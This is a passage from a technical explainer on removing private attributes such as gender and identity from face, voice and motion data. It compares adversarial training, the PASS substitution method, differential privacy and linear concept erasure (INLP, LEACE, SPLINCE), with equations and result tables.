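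Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained a new gender classifier on the transformed photos, using the true labels. It reached 60.3% accuracy, for a NAG of 17.4%. They point out that this is still far below the 97.7% on the original photos, and that they would not release the gender labels. But an attacker with access to the transformation could create a training set by transforming photos of people whose gender they already know.

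Even 60.3% underestimates the leakage, because anyone who can name a person can look up that person's gender. If each identity label in Adience stands for one person, the identity classifier gives an attacker at least 72.6% accuracy on gender, more than either of the reported gender classifiers. If a release hid gender completely, no one could name the right person more than 52.4% of the time.

A test on the voice recordings gives an even clearer case. Chen and colleagues used the 2024 MaSS to hide the speaker's gender while preserving identity. They reported a gender NAG of 0%, meaning the adversary was no better than the 80% accuracy of always answering "male". The identity NAG was 96.3%, which corresponds to naming the correct speaker about 94.5% of the time. Knowing the speaker reveals their gender, so gender could be recovered with at least that accuracy from recordings that had apparently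 given the adversary no information about it.

### Why the adversary underestimates leakage

The reason is in the estimate itself. True leakage depends on P(S|X′), the actual probability of the private attribute given the released data. The adversary provides only its own version, which we can write as P_φ(S|X′). The true leakage and the estimate are

I(X′;S) = average of ln [ P(S|X′) / P(S) ]

I_φ(X′;S) = average of ln [ P_φ(S|X′) / P(S) ]

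Subtracting the second from the first removes P(S):

I(X′;S) − I_φ(X′;S) = average of ln [ P(S|X′) / P_φ(S|X′) ]

The right side is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's. It measures how much worse predictions get when they use the adversary's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so the adversary's estimate is a lower bound on leakage, as Chen and colleagues prove in the PASS paper.

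Training the transformation lowers this bound. It can remove information about gender, which reduces the true leakage, or encode that information in a form from which the current adversary predicts gender poorly, which only widens the gap between the bound and the true leakage. Both reduce the loss, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

An adversary that is too simple can miss all of the leakage. Suppose the release consists of two binary digits. The first is a coin toss, and the second equals the first for women and differs from it for men. Neither digit alone reveals anything about gender, but comparing them reveals it with certainty. A logistic regression that uses a weighted sum of the digits achieves its lowest loss by ignoring both and predicting the population shares. It therefore estimates zero leakage, while the true leakage, if 40% of the people are men, is the full 0.673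 nats. A neural network with a single hidden layer could easily learn the comparison.

Real adversaries are larger networks, but the transformation changes while they train, so they are always learning from a slightly outdated version. Klein and Nabi also blame the adversaries' weakness on differences in how fast the competing networks learn. Once the transformation is fixed, an attacker can train a new classifier on its output for as long as necessary.

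The lower bound does no harm when the aim is to preserve an attribute. If the cooperating classifier finds 0.6 nats of information about smiling, the release contains at least that much. When the aim is privacy, the bound can understate how much private information remains. Chen and colleagues derived the same KL gap for useful attributes in the 2024 MaSS paper, and used it to explain why the cooperating classifier should keep training instead of staying frozen as it does in ALR. They let the adversary keep training as well, but still relied on its final loss and accuracy as evidence of privacy.

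For an attribute with two values, the remaining leakage cannot exceed H(S), which is at most 0.693 nats, although Chen and colleagues call it "potentially unbounded" in the PASS paper. Only the gap between the leakage and the adversary's estimate of it has no limit. An adversary that gives the true answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and its estimate in the example above would be about −3.9 nats. Mutual information can't be negative, so a value this low suggests that the adversary is confidently wrong and that an attacker may only need to reverse its answers.

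### Training a new attacker

The remedy is to stop updating the transformation and train a new classifier on its output. Chen and colleagues call this the Probing Attack. The attacker runs photos with known private attributes through the transformation, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict those attributes from the transformed photos.

The attack applies equally to transformations that use random noise. In the standard test, the attacker has the protector's training data and trains a medium-sized neural network. This is more data than the hospital in the earlier example would have, but anyone who can submit photos to a public service and has a labelled dataset such as CelebA could easily collect as much.

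Chen and colleagues first used the attack on Motion Sense, the phone motion data from 24 people that they had also used for MaSS. The private attributes were gender and identity, and the useful attribute was what the person was doing. They trained six methods and scored each one twice, once with the jointly trained adversary and once with a retrained attacker. The table gives the NAG in each case:

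| Method | Gender, joint adversary | Gender, retrained attacker | Identity, joint adversary | Identity, retrained attacker | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% | 86.9% |
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| MSDA | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 93.0% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% | 90.5% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% | 93.7% |
| MaSS (2024) | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% | 93.8% |

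For MaSS, the joint adversary predicted gender with 57.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 57.0% from guessing, while the retrained attacker reached 83.7%. The retrained attacker also identified the correct person 48.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the joint adversary.

The joint scores don't even rank the methods correctly. BDQ looks worst for gender under the joint adversary but best under the retrained attacker, so choosing a method by its joint score would have ruled out the one that leaked least. GAP goes from a perfect score under the joint adversary to 64.2% under the retrained attacker.

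There is only weak evidence that BDQ's result comes from its aim of making the adversary unsure. ALR, which has the same aim, also leaked slightly less about gender than the other four methods, but results across the three training runs spanned 9.4 percentage points for BDQ and 7.5 for ALR. The advantage also disappeared in a second test, where the protector had only half the training data and the attacker had all of it. In that test, the NAG for gender was 67.2% for BDQ and 69.5% for ALR, compared with 64.3% to 68.0% for the other methods. Uncertainty is a better target in principle, and Martinsson and colleagues found that it helped on CelebA, but a later attacker still recovers more than the adversary does.

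The activity scores show the same problem. When Chen and colleagues tested the transformed data with an activity classifier trained only on original recordings, the NAG for MaSS, PPDAR and BDQ was 0.0%. The classifier's accuracy on MaSS data was 14.8%, far below the 46.6% from guessing. Yet a classifier tuned on the transformed data scored 93.8% for MaSS, so the data still contained information about activity in a form that the original classifier couldn't use. The joint adversary's failure doesn't show that MaSS had erased gender, just as the original classifier's failure doesn't show that it had erased activity.

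Chen and colleagues ran all six methods themselves, in a paper that uses the results to argue for a seventh, PASS. PASS doesn't train against an adversary. It scored 0.0% for gender and identity under the same attack and 98.1% for activity. More careful tuning might have improved some of the other methods' results. Poor treatment of a rival probably doesn't explain the MaSS result, though, because five of the PASS paper's researchers had also developed MaSS. Their earlier test on Adience had also found leakage that the adversary missed. Martinsson and colleagues had independently chosen retrained classifiers for their evaluation because these are much stronger than fixed ones.

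The gap varies between datasets. It was 17.4% for MaSS on Adience and 63.8 points on Motion Sense. On the voice recordings, a retrained attacker's NAG for gender was 88.9%. On CelebA, the attack recovered at least 83% of the original advantage for "Male" from each of these methods. The experiments also differed in their useful attributes and network designs, so the figures don't show how much the kind of data affected the results.

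A retrained attacker also gives only a lower bound, because its probabilities may differ from the true ones and a stronger classifier might find more. Klein and Nabi checked this with a probe that had about twice the capacity of their usual one. It identified 0.9% of CelebA faces instead of 0.7%. The increase is small, but both figures are well above chance, which is below 0.1%, so some information about identity remained. They acknowledge that no experiment can guarantee privacy against every untried attacker.

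### Destroying too much

Adversarial training can also fail by removing nearly everything else along with the private attribute. In the Adience experiment, ALR, BDQ and PPDAR left gender with a NAG between 0% and 1.3%, and age and identity scored no higher. These three methods preserve only useful attributes that have labels, and none had labels in that test. Training therefore did not penalize the loss of useful information, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods would preserve labelled attributes.

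The 2022 version of MaSS shows the same collapse on embeddings. Chen and colleagues started from FaceNet embeddings of Adience photos, each a list of 512 numbers, and tried to hide identity while keeping age and gender. A small network calculates a change for each embedding, adds it, and rescales the result to length 1. They then added the preservation terms in stages:

| Training | Identity accuracy | Age accuracy | Gender accuracy |
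|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 90.8% | 89.1% | 97.4% |
| Suppression, with a penalty on large changes | 0.0% | 33.8% | 73.5% |
| Contrastive term added | 0.6% | 78.5% | 95.7% |
| Age and gender labels added | 0.6% | 86.9% | 96.7% |

The contrastive term restored most of the lost information without using any age or gender labels. The identity figures need more caution, because the classifiers that produced them were trained on the original embeddings and stayed frozen while the transformation was trained to defeat them. Their 0.6% accuracy shows that they no longer work, but a new classifier trained on the transformed embeddings might have identified far more people. For age and gender, frozen classifiers make the result more convincing, because they show that a recipient could use existing classifiers without retraining them.

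GAP's distance limit didn't prevent collapse either. On the voice recordings, GAP reduced a retrained attacker's NAG for gender to 13.3%, by far the lowest among the six adversarial methods, but it did so mostly by ruining the recordings. GAP had no digit labels, and its NAG for the spoken digit was only 21.2%, compared with more than 99% for the other five methods. Almost nothing remained of the speaker's accent, age or identity.

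Gradient reversal can also remove useful information. It pushes the network away from any feature that helps predict the private attribute, even if that feature is useful for something else. Face shape, hair and makeup, for example, help predict gender but also help distinguish one person from another. A reversed gradient that is too weak leaves the private attribute readable, while one that is too strong can lead the network to produce embeddings that contain little information about anyone. The protector has to tune its strength for each dataset, and can recognise a good setting only by testing how well both the private and the useful attributes can be predicted from the embeddings.

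Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) face an extreme version of this conflict in *TraceDiffusion*, which generates synthetic faces that share a real person's attributes without reproducing the person. They train two encoders on CelebA, one for the 40 attribute labels and one for identity. The identity encoder has to ignore attributes such as hair colour and age, which make up much of what distinguishes people.

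Each encoder has its own training task, so neither can meet its privacy requirement by producing embeddings that carry no information. Dombrowski and colleagues penalise an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between each encoder's embeddings and the labels or identities it should ignore. An upper bound suits privacy better than an adversary's lower bound, because reducing the upper bound also limits the true leakage. But the bound is reliable only if the probabilities in it are accurate, and another neural network has to estimate them. The researchers therefore test the trained identity encoder's embeddings with an attribute classifier, and the embeddings have to pass before the image generators start training.

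The generated faces suggest that the separation largely worked. When the generator received only the attribute embedding, a search by identity found the right person 1.1% of the time, close to chance. With the identity embedding, the search succeeded more than 62% of the time, so the identity encoder had not collapsed. However, these searches used only the generated pictures. An attacker with the attribute embeddings could train a classifier on them directly and might find traces of identity that the generator never used.

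## Replacing each face with another chosen at random

PASS (Chen et al., ICML 2025) releases only photos from a fixed pool of 4,096. For each incoming photo, a neural network assigns a probability to every photo in the pool. PASS then draws one at random using these probabilities and releases it in place of the original. Because there are so few possible outputs, the training program can estimate how often each one replaces a photo of a man or a woman, so it needs no adversary.

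On CelebA, a retrained attacker predicted "Male" from the substitutes with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for guessing. The same attack was at least 92.2% accurate against each of six adversarial methods. The drawback of substitution is that the recipient gets a photo of a different person.

### How PASS picks a substitute

The program first fills the pool with 4,096 photos drawn at random from the training set. Each input photo x then goes through four steps:

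1. A pre-trained FaceNet network and two further layers turn the photo, cropped to 160×160 pixels, into an embedding f(x) of 512 numbers.
2. The program also stores 512 numbers, g(x′), for each pool photo x′. It calculates the cosine of the angle between f(x) and every g(x′).
3. A softmax turns the 4,096 cosines into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The program draws one pool photo according to these probabilities and releases it.

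The softmax is

P(x′|x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(x′)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(f(x), g(x″)) / τ)

where the sum runs over all pool photos x″ and the temperature τ is 0.01. A temperature this low magnifies small differences. If three pool photos had cosines of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75 and the rest were far lower, their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

Training adjusts the numbers in g(x′) directly, as free parameters, so a face can end up close to a pool photo that looks nothing like it. The two photos need only be similar in the traits that training rewards, although Chen and colleagues tell lay readers that PASS replaces each data point with "another similar example".

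PASS uses the embeddings only to choose the substitute. The recipient sees an unaltered photo from the pool, not f(x) or g(x′). In their voice experiments, Chen and colleagues first ran every recording through HuBERT, a speech network, so PASS released the feature list of another recording. A protector could similarly fill the pool with face embeddings, although the CelebA test used photos.

### Three terms in the loss

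With one private attribute S, the training program minimises

loss = −H(X′|S) + λ · Σⱼ Lⱼ + μ · H(X′|X)

The first term, H(X′|S), concerns privacy. It is the entropy of the substitutes within each gender, averaged over the genders. Raising it spreads the substitutes for both men and women over the whole pool. If both spread evenly, every pool photo is equally likely to replace a man or a woman, so the substitute reveals nothing about the original person's gender.

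Each Lⱼ concerns one useful attribute:

Lⱼ = ln|Uⱼ| · average of −ln P(U′ⱼ = Uⱼ | x)

Here |Uⱼ| is the number of values the attribute can take, and the probability is the total that the softmax gives to pool photos with the same label as the input. If 90% of a smiling face's probability falls on smiling pool photos, its contribution is 0.693 × 0.105, or 0.073. If all of the probability falls on smiling photos, the contribution is zero.

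The last term, H(X′|X), measures how widely the substitutes drawn for a single input vary. Lowering it gives each person a narrower range of substitutes, which lets a recipient infer more about traits that nobody labelled. This term conflicts with the first, and the compromise gives each person few possible substitutes while the substitutes for each gender together cover the pool.

The PASS paper's main text puts minus signs in front of λ and μ. With the terms defined as above, that would reward substitutes with the wrong labels. The derivation in the appendix has plus signs. The patent application, *Systems and Methods for Utility-Preserving Private Attribute Suppression* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in effect has plus signs too, because it describes a method that minimises both the cross-entropy on useful attributes and the entropy of the substitution probabilities.

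The default weights for CelebA can be read in two ways, and λ = 0.5 with μ = 0.2 is the more likely reading. It gives the two useful attributes together the same weight as the private one, which fits the stated aim of balancing them. It also always keeps μ below the number of private attributes, as the paper's main proof requires.

That proof shows that the average loss plus a constant is never lower than the information-theoretic objective, so reducing the loss reduces an upper bound on the objective. The bound is loose, because even if every substitute had the right labels, it would exceed the objective by at least λ nats for each useful attribute, or 1 nat in total with the more likely weights. An embedding or photo can leak at most about 0.68 nats about gender, which is less than that total, so a low loss can't establish privacy by itself and the evidence has to come from attacks.

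### Four kinds of face

Suppose smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women each make up a quarter of a population, and the pool has four photos, one of each kind. With one private and one useful attribute, λ is 1 and μ is 0.2 however one reads the paper. The table compares four possible substitution rules.

| Substitute | −H(X′\|S) | Useful term | H(X′\|X) | Loss | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Recipient's accuracy on smile |
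|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo of the same kind | −1.386 + 0.693 = −0.693 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 100% | 100% |
| Any of the four photos, at random | −1.386 | 0.480 | 1.386 | −0.629 | 50% | 50% |
| Either photo with the right expression, at random | −1.386 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.248 | 50% | 100% |
| Always the man with the right expression | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 50% | 100% |

The third rule has the lowest loss. It replaces a smiling person of either gender with a smiling man half the time and a smiling woman the other half. The gender visible in the released photo therefore gives no information about the gender of the original person.

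The fourth rule hides gender just as well, yet it has the same loss as the first, which hides nothing. Leakage is H(X′) − H(X′|S), and the loss replaces H(X′), the overall variety of the released photos, with the largest value the pool allows. This substitution is accurate only if the rule uses all the pool photos about equally often, but the fourth rule uses only two of the four. Under PASS's original objective, the third and fourth rules would rank equally and the first would rank much lower.

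Suppose half the people of each kind wear glasses, and that in the pool the two men wear them and the two women don't. A rule could give everyone with glasses the photo of the man with the matching expression, and everyone else the photo of the woman with the matching expression. The attacker is still right only half the time, but the recipient learns both whether the person is smiling and whether they wear glasses. The loss drops to −1.386, below every rule in the table, even though this rule uses no randomness. Gender stays hidden as long as each photo goes to men and women in the right proportions, and a random draw is only one way to achieve that.

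### Results on CelebA

Chen and colleagues hid "Male", kept "Smiling" and "Young", and withheld the labels for three other attributes until the evaluation. They trained PASS for 50 passes over the data, then trained a new attacker on the substitutes for another 50. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Male (private) | Smiling | Young | Attractive | Mouth slightly open | High cheekbones |
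|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 98.9% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Guessing | 59.4% | 50.8% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| ALR | 98.8% | 92.5% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 93.7% | 86.6% |
| GAP | 92.2% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| MSDA | 95.5% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| BDQ | 98.7% | 92.4% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 86.6% |
| PPDAR | 98.7% | 92.5% | 87.6% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 86.6% |
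| MaSS | 97.7% | 91.8% | 86.2% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| PASS | 61.3% | 92.2% | 85.2% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

PASS hid gender far better than the others and lost almost nothing on smiles. Some of the loss on "Young" was unavoidable, because the exact age label alone would give an attacker about 66% accuracy on gender. Except for GAP on open mouths and cheekbones, the adversarial methods kept more of the three withheld attributes, but mostly because they had removed so little.

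PASS's mNAG, the average NAG of the useful attributes minus that of the private ones, was 72.9%. The adversarial methods scored between −15.9% and 2.3%, and the four differential privacy methods between −14.2% and −7.2%. SPAct, which trains a transformation to remove general features instead of a named attribute, left "Male" at 91.5%.

The comparison reports only one setting of each competing method on CelebA. A stronger suppression weight might have lowered the "Male" score further for some of them, but the table doesn't show how much usefulness they would have lost. Tuning alone seems unlikely to close the 30-point gap while keeping the smile score at 92%, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

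The 61.3% figure may also understate what an attacker could achieve. The best attack on PASS ignores what the faces look like and counts how often each of the 4,096 pool photos replaced a man, then guesses whichever gender that photo replaced more often. Chen and colleagues instead used a medium-sized neural network, which had to learn to ignore the visible gender of the person in the photo. Their training set has only about 40 photos for every pool photo, so an attacker with a larger labelled collection could estimate these frequencies more accurately.

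On the phone motion data, the retrained attacker still predicted gender and identity no better than chance when the protector had half the training data and the attacker had all of it. However, the NAG for activity fell from 98.1% to 95.7%.

The voice recordings allow a consistency check, because a release that fully hides gender could let someone name at most 80% of the speakers correctly. When Chen and colleagues set PASS to hide gender and preserve identity, accent, age and the spoken digit, a classifier named the right speaker 72.7% of the time. An attacker guessed gender correctly 79.4% of the time, no better than always answering "male". These figures are compatible, so PASS passes the check that MaSS failed.

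Chen and colleagues also used the voice recordings to see how much PASS depends on its settings. Gender stayed hidden throughout:

- Changing λ from a tenth of its default to five times its default raised the NAG for the spoken digit from 88.5% to 99.0%.
- With μ at zero, nothing survived of the speaker's accent, age or identity. At the default of 0.2, their NAGs were between 28% and 50%, and at 0.5 they were slightly lower.
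- A pool of 1,024 recordings gave an mNAG of 51.1%. Every larger pool, from 2,048 up to the entire training set of 24,000, scored between 54% and 55%.
- Changing the pool from 90% male to 90% female made almost no difference, as the four-photo example would predict.

### Hiding smiles while keeping open mouths

In another CelebA experiment, Chen and colleagues moved attributes one by one from the useful list to the private list. The attributes not named in the first column stayed on the useful list, and their labels were available during training.

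| Private attributes | Male | Smiling | Young | Attractive | Mouth slightly open | High cheekbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 60.8% | 91.5% | 83.3% | 73.6% | 93.1% | 84.1% |
| Male, Smiling | 63.2% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Male, Smiling, Young | 64.9% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 91.5% | 78.9% |
| Male, Smiling, Young, Attractive | 61.6% | 81.2% | 75.2% | 55.3% | 92.8% | 83.0% |
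| All except High cheekbones | 62.1% | 83.3% | 75.2% | 56.0% | 70.7% | 85.4% |

The first row supports the earlier explanation for the loss on open mouths. Once PASS had the mouth labels, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 93.1% while gender stayed as well hidden as before. Accuracy on "attractive" also rose, from 68.9% to 73.6%, but stayed well below the 82.0% on original photos. The correlation between "attractive" and gender may explain part of that gap.

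PASS failed to hide smiles in every other row, where the attacker's accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 83.3%, compared with 50.8% for guessing. Smiles usually change the mouth and cheeks, so a release that shows those clearly also reveals the smile. In the last row, high cheekbones were the only trait PASS was meant to keep, and the attacker recognised smiles almost as accurately as the recipient recognised high cheekbones. CelebA's labellers probably marked high cheekbones mainly on people who were smiling.

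Chen and colleagues describe PASS as robust to these combinations, citing its high mNAG even for closely related attributes. But PASS fails to hide smiles in the last row, where the attacker keeps 77.2% of the original advantage on them. The mNAG there is still 64.4% because it averages over five private attributes. A protector who needs to hide smiles would have to give up more information about mouths and cheekbones, for example by lowering λ.

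### Randomised response and differential privacy

PASS resembles randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a simple version, a respondent secretly tosses two coins before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, then lies if both land heads and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can be sure that a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher knows the odds of a lie and can estimate how many respondents have "yes" as their true answer. If that share is π, the expected share who say yes is 0.25 + 0.5π.

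Local differential privacy turns this kind of deniability into a definition. A random procedure Q satisfies it at level ε, in the form that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, use, if for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ and any set A of outputs

Q(A|x₁) ≤ e^ε · Q(A|x₂)

At ε = 0, the output has to be independent of the input. In the coin example, a true answer is three times as likely as a false one, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

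Chen and colleagues call PASS "a generalized randomized response method", in which the output is a photo from the pool instead of a yes or no. This describes the procedure well, but PASS doesn't provide the usual privacy guarantee. Local differential privacy limits how much the output probabilities can differ between any two inputs, including a smiling and an unsmiling face, and PASS deliberately gives those two very different substitutes. Because a softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, ε is finite, but with a temperature of 0.01 and 4,096 photos, the formula only guarantees that it is below about 208, which is too weak a guarantee to provide meaningful protection.

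The theorem in the PASS paper is narrower. Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows the true probability of "Male" for every pool photo. Each person has an average score, which is the probability this attacker would give to "Male", averaged over the substitutes that person might receive. The theorem assumes that for every pool photo x′

KL(P(S|x′) ‖ P(S)) ≤ γ

so that nobody's substitute shifts the attacker far from the population shares. The average scores of any two people then differ by at most √(2γ). This limits what the attacker can infer about gender and leaves the rest of the released photo unprotected.

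Training works on an average, so it doesn't enforce the condition for every photo. Suppose one release in a thousand uses a pool photo that only men receive. For those photos the divergence is 0.90 nats and √(2γ) is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet they add only 0.0009 nats to the average leakage.

On CelebA, always guessing "not male" is right 59.4% of the time. The attacker did better, so it must have found some photos that replaced men more often than they replaced women. Men make up only 40.6% of the test photos, so the divergence for any such photo is at least 0.018 nats. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a difference of less than 19 percentage points between two people's average scores, however small the average leakage is.

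A guarantee that allows exceptions would fit PASS better. In *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy*, Wang and Tay (2023) start from a strict standard that no output may change the probability of any private value by more than a factor of e^ε. They then relax it to allow failure with a small probability δ, and show how single-number measures of leakage relate to the relaxed version. For example, if the average leakage is 0.001 nats, at most a tenth of the releases can have a divergence above 0.01, because divergences can't be negative. Most people would be well protected, but no particular person would be guaranteed that protection.

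Wang and Tay also define differential privacy directly for the private attribute, by comparing the outputs for men as a group with those for women as a group. This is closer to what PASS tries to achieve, because it allows smiling and unsmiling people to receive different photos. A stronger form of their relaxed standard, which must hold for all private values at once, implies this kind of differential privacy with 2ε in place of ε. The allowance for exceptions, δ, is divided by the share of the rarest private value, which makes it about two and a half times as large for "Male" in CelebA.

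### Retraining, false records and the people in the pool

A protector who wants to hide another attribute has to retrain PASS, because a rule that hides gender may not hide age. The rule may assign each pool photo to men and women in the right proportions but not to old and young people. The adversarial methods have the same limitation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but retraining PASS takes less computation because it only calculates embeddings and cosines instead of generating new images. Retraining doesn't affect photos already released under the old rule.

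The released record also gives a false description of the individual. Kairouz and colleagues consider analysts who want statistics about a population rather than individual records. PASS suits such analysts fairly well if the statistic concerns an attribute it preserved. It would also suit an app that only needs to respond to a smile. It can't support face verification, because the released face belongs to somebody else. Anyone using unlabelled traits to make decisions about individuals would often be wrong. In the main CelebA test, even a classifier trained on the substitutes misjudged a fifth of the open mouths.

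The false records can also mislead an analyst, because the released photos show the gender of the pool members rather than the users. A table of visible gender against smiling would therefore reflect the pool and the substitution rule, and could show a pattern that doesn't exist among the users.

One practical advantage of releasing real samples is that existing classifiers can still work on them. On the motion data, a classifier trained only on original recordings had a NAG of 97.6% for activity on PASS's output, almost as high as one tuned on the substitutes. Classifiers trained only on original recordings had failed on the output of MaSS, PPDAR and BDQ.

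PASS protects the people who submit photos by exposing the people in the pool, whose faces it releases unaltered, with gender and every other visible trait intact. If the program used all pool photos equally often, a million releases would include each one about 244 times. A recipient would see the whole pool after roughly 36,000 releases on average, so the protector couldn't keep the pool secret for long. A recipient who doesn't know about the substitution could also mistake a pool member for the user and wrongly connect that person with a place or an activity.

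Differential privacy for the submitted photos wouldn't protect the people in the pool, because their photos are the output. A protector could recruit volunteers who agree to have their faces published, or fill the pool with synthetic faces. The voice experiments suggest that the pool's gender balance would matter little, but Chen and colleagues drew every pool from the training data, so they didn't test how well substitution works with faces from other sources.

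## Erasing an attribute from finished embeddings

An operator who has only the finished embeddings can hide an attribute by editing them. This approach, called concept erasure, needs neither the original photos nor a new embedding network. The simplest methods apply a single formula, which is proven to stop a linear classifier from learning the attribute through ordinary training. But when Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tried such an edit on CelebA embeddings in *MANCE*, a small neural network could still tell the gender of nearly every face. Newer methods are designed to stop neural networks too. Some reduced the network to guessing, but none did so while preserving traits as closely tied to gender as lipstick.

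### An attribute as a direction

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. If w is the vector of weights, the classifier only responds to how far the embedding x extends in the direction of w. Subtracting that part gives

x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

and the classifier then gives every face the same score. This operation projects the embeddings onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of all directions at right angles to w.

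A new classifier may still predict gender from another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore train a linear classifier, project out its direction, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" reports a test of INLP on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The test used thousands of words that lean male or female. At first, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

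INLP can also remove more than it needs to. As an invented example, let g be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let s be 1 for smiling faces and −1 for the rest. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and each face has the two-number embedding (g + s, s).

| Face | Original | After one round of INLP | After dropping the first number | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling man | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
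| Unsmiling man | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Smiling woman | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Unsmiling woman | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The best linear classifier for gender subtracts the second number from the first, so w is (1, −1). After INLP projects out that direction, the embeddings lie on a line, and a new classifier that labels every face above 1 as a man is right for three of the four kinds of face. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so every embedding becomes (0, 0) and no longer encodes either gender or smiling.

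### Why equal means stop linear classifiers

The last column of the table comes from LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that an embedding has linear guardedness exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. For gender, this means men and women must have the same average for each number in the embedding.

Suppose a classifier gives each embedding x the score b + w·x, and its loss is a convex function of that score, as the usual −ln loss is. The average of a convex function is never lower than the function's value at the average. The average loss for men is therefore at least the loss the classifier would have if every man had the men's mean embedding, and the same holds for women. If the two means are equal, both mean embeddings get the same score, so the classifier can do no better than giving everyone a constant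 score. If the means differ, a classifier can get a lower −ln loss than the best constant score by setting w to a small multiple of the difference between them.

The argument fails for nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example of a release with two binary digits, the digits match for women and differ for men. Both genders average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would leave this release unchanged, and a neural network could predict gender from it perfectly.

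Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is 1 for three quarters of the men and −3 for the rest, and −1 for three quarters of the women and 3 for the rest. Both means are zero, so a logistic regression trained on these numbers learns nothing. Yet classifying everyone with a positive number as a man is right 75% of the time. He et al. similarly note that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, a ranking measure, when the means are equal. They add that the means are equal only in the data used to fit the eraser, and may differ somewhat for new people.

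### The LEACE formula

Many transformations equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean embedding. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ. This is called whitening. It rescales and mixes the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1.
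2. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the whitened group means.
3. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from the original embedding.

For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between the two group means, then

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction in brackets is a linear estimate of the person's gender, and LEACE moves each embedding along δ by that amount.

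In the example, μ is (0, 0) and the group means are (1, 0) for men and (−1, 0) for women, so δ is (2, 0). The variances are 2 and 1, and the covariance is 1. The fraction is half the first number minus half the second, which is 0.5 for every man and −0.5 for every woman. LEACE therefore lowers the first number by 1 for men and raises it by 1 for women. This leaves (s, s), which encodes the smile but not the gender.

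Dropping the first number would also equalise the means, but that number contains information about the smile too. Whitening separates the two traits by placing the four kinds of face at the corners of a square, with gender along one side and smiling along the other, so gender can be removed without affecting smiling. Dropping the first number changes the embeddings by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with the same guarantee as LEACE has a smaller average.

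The theorem also explains why one projection can replace dozens. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) protected word embeddings from linear classifiers by projecting out only the difference between the means. This worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased grammatical categories from a language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without completing the erasure, while LEACE removed 17. They also erased gender from embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

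Those tests used text. He and colleagues have since applied LEACE to faces, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. They also applied a variant that equalises the means separately for each value of the useful attribute.

### Preserving a chosen label with SPLINCE

LEACE takes no account of which attributes are useful. If smiling is correlated with gender, the difference between men and women partly points in the direction of a smile, and LEACE removes some of the smile with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, first called SPLICE and now SPLINCE, looks for the smallest edit r(x) = Ax + b that satisfies

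A · Cov(x, S) = 0 and A · Cov(x, U) = Cov(x, U)

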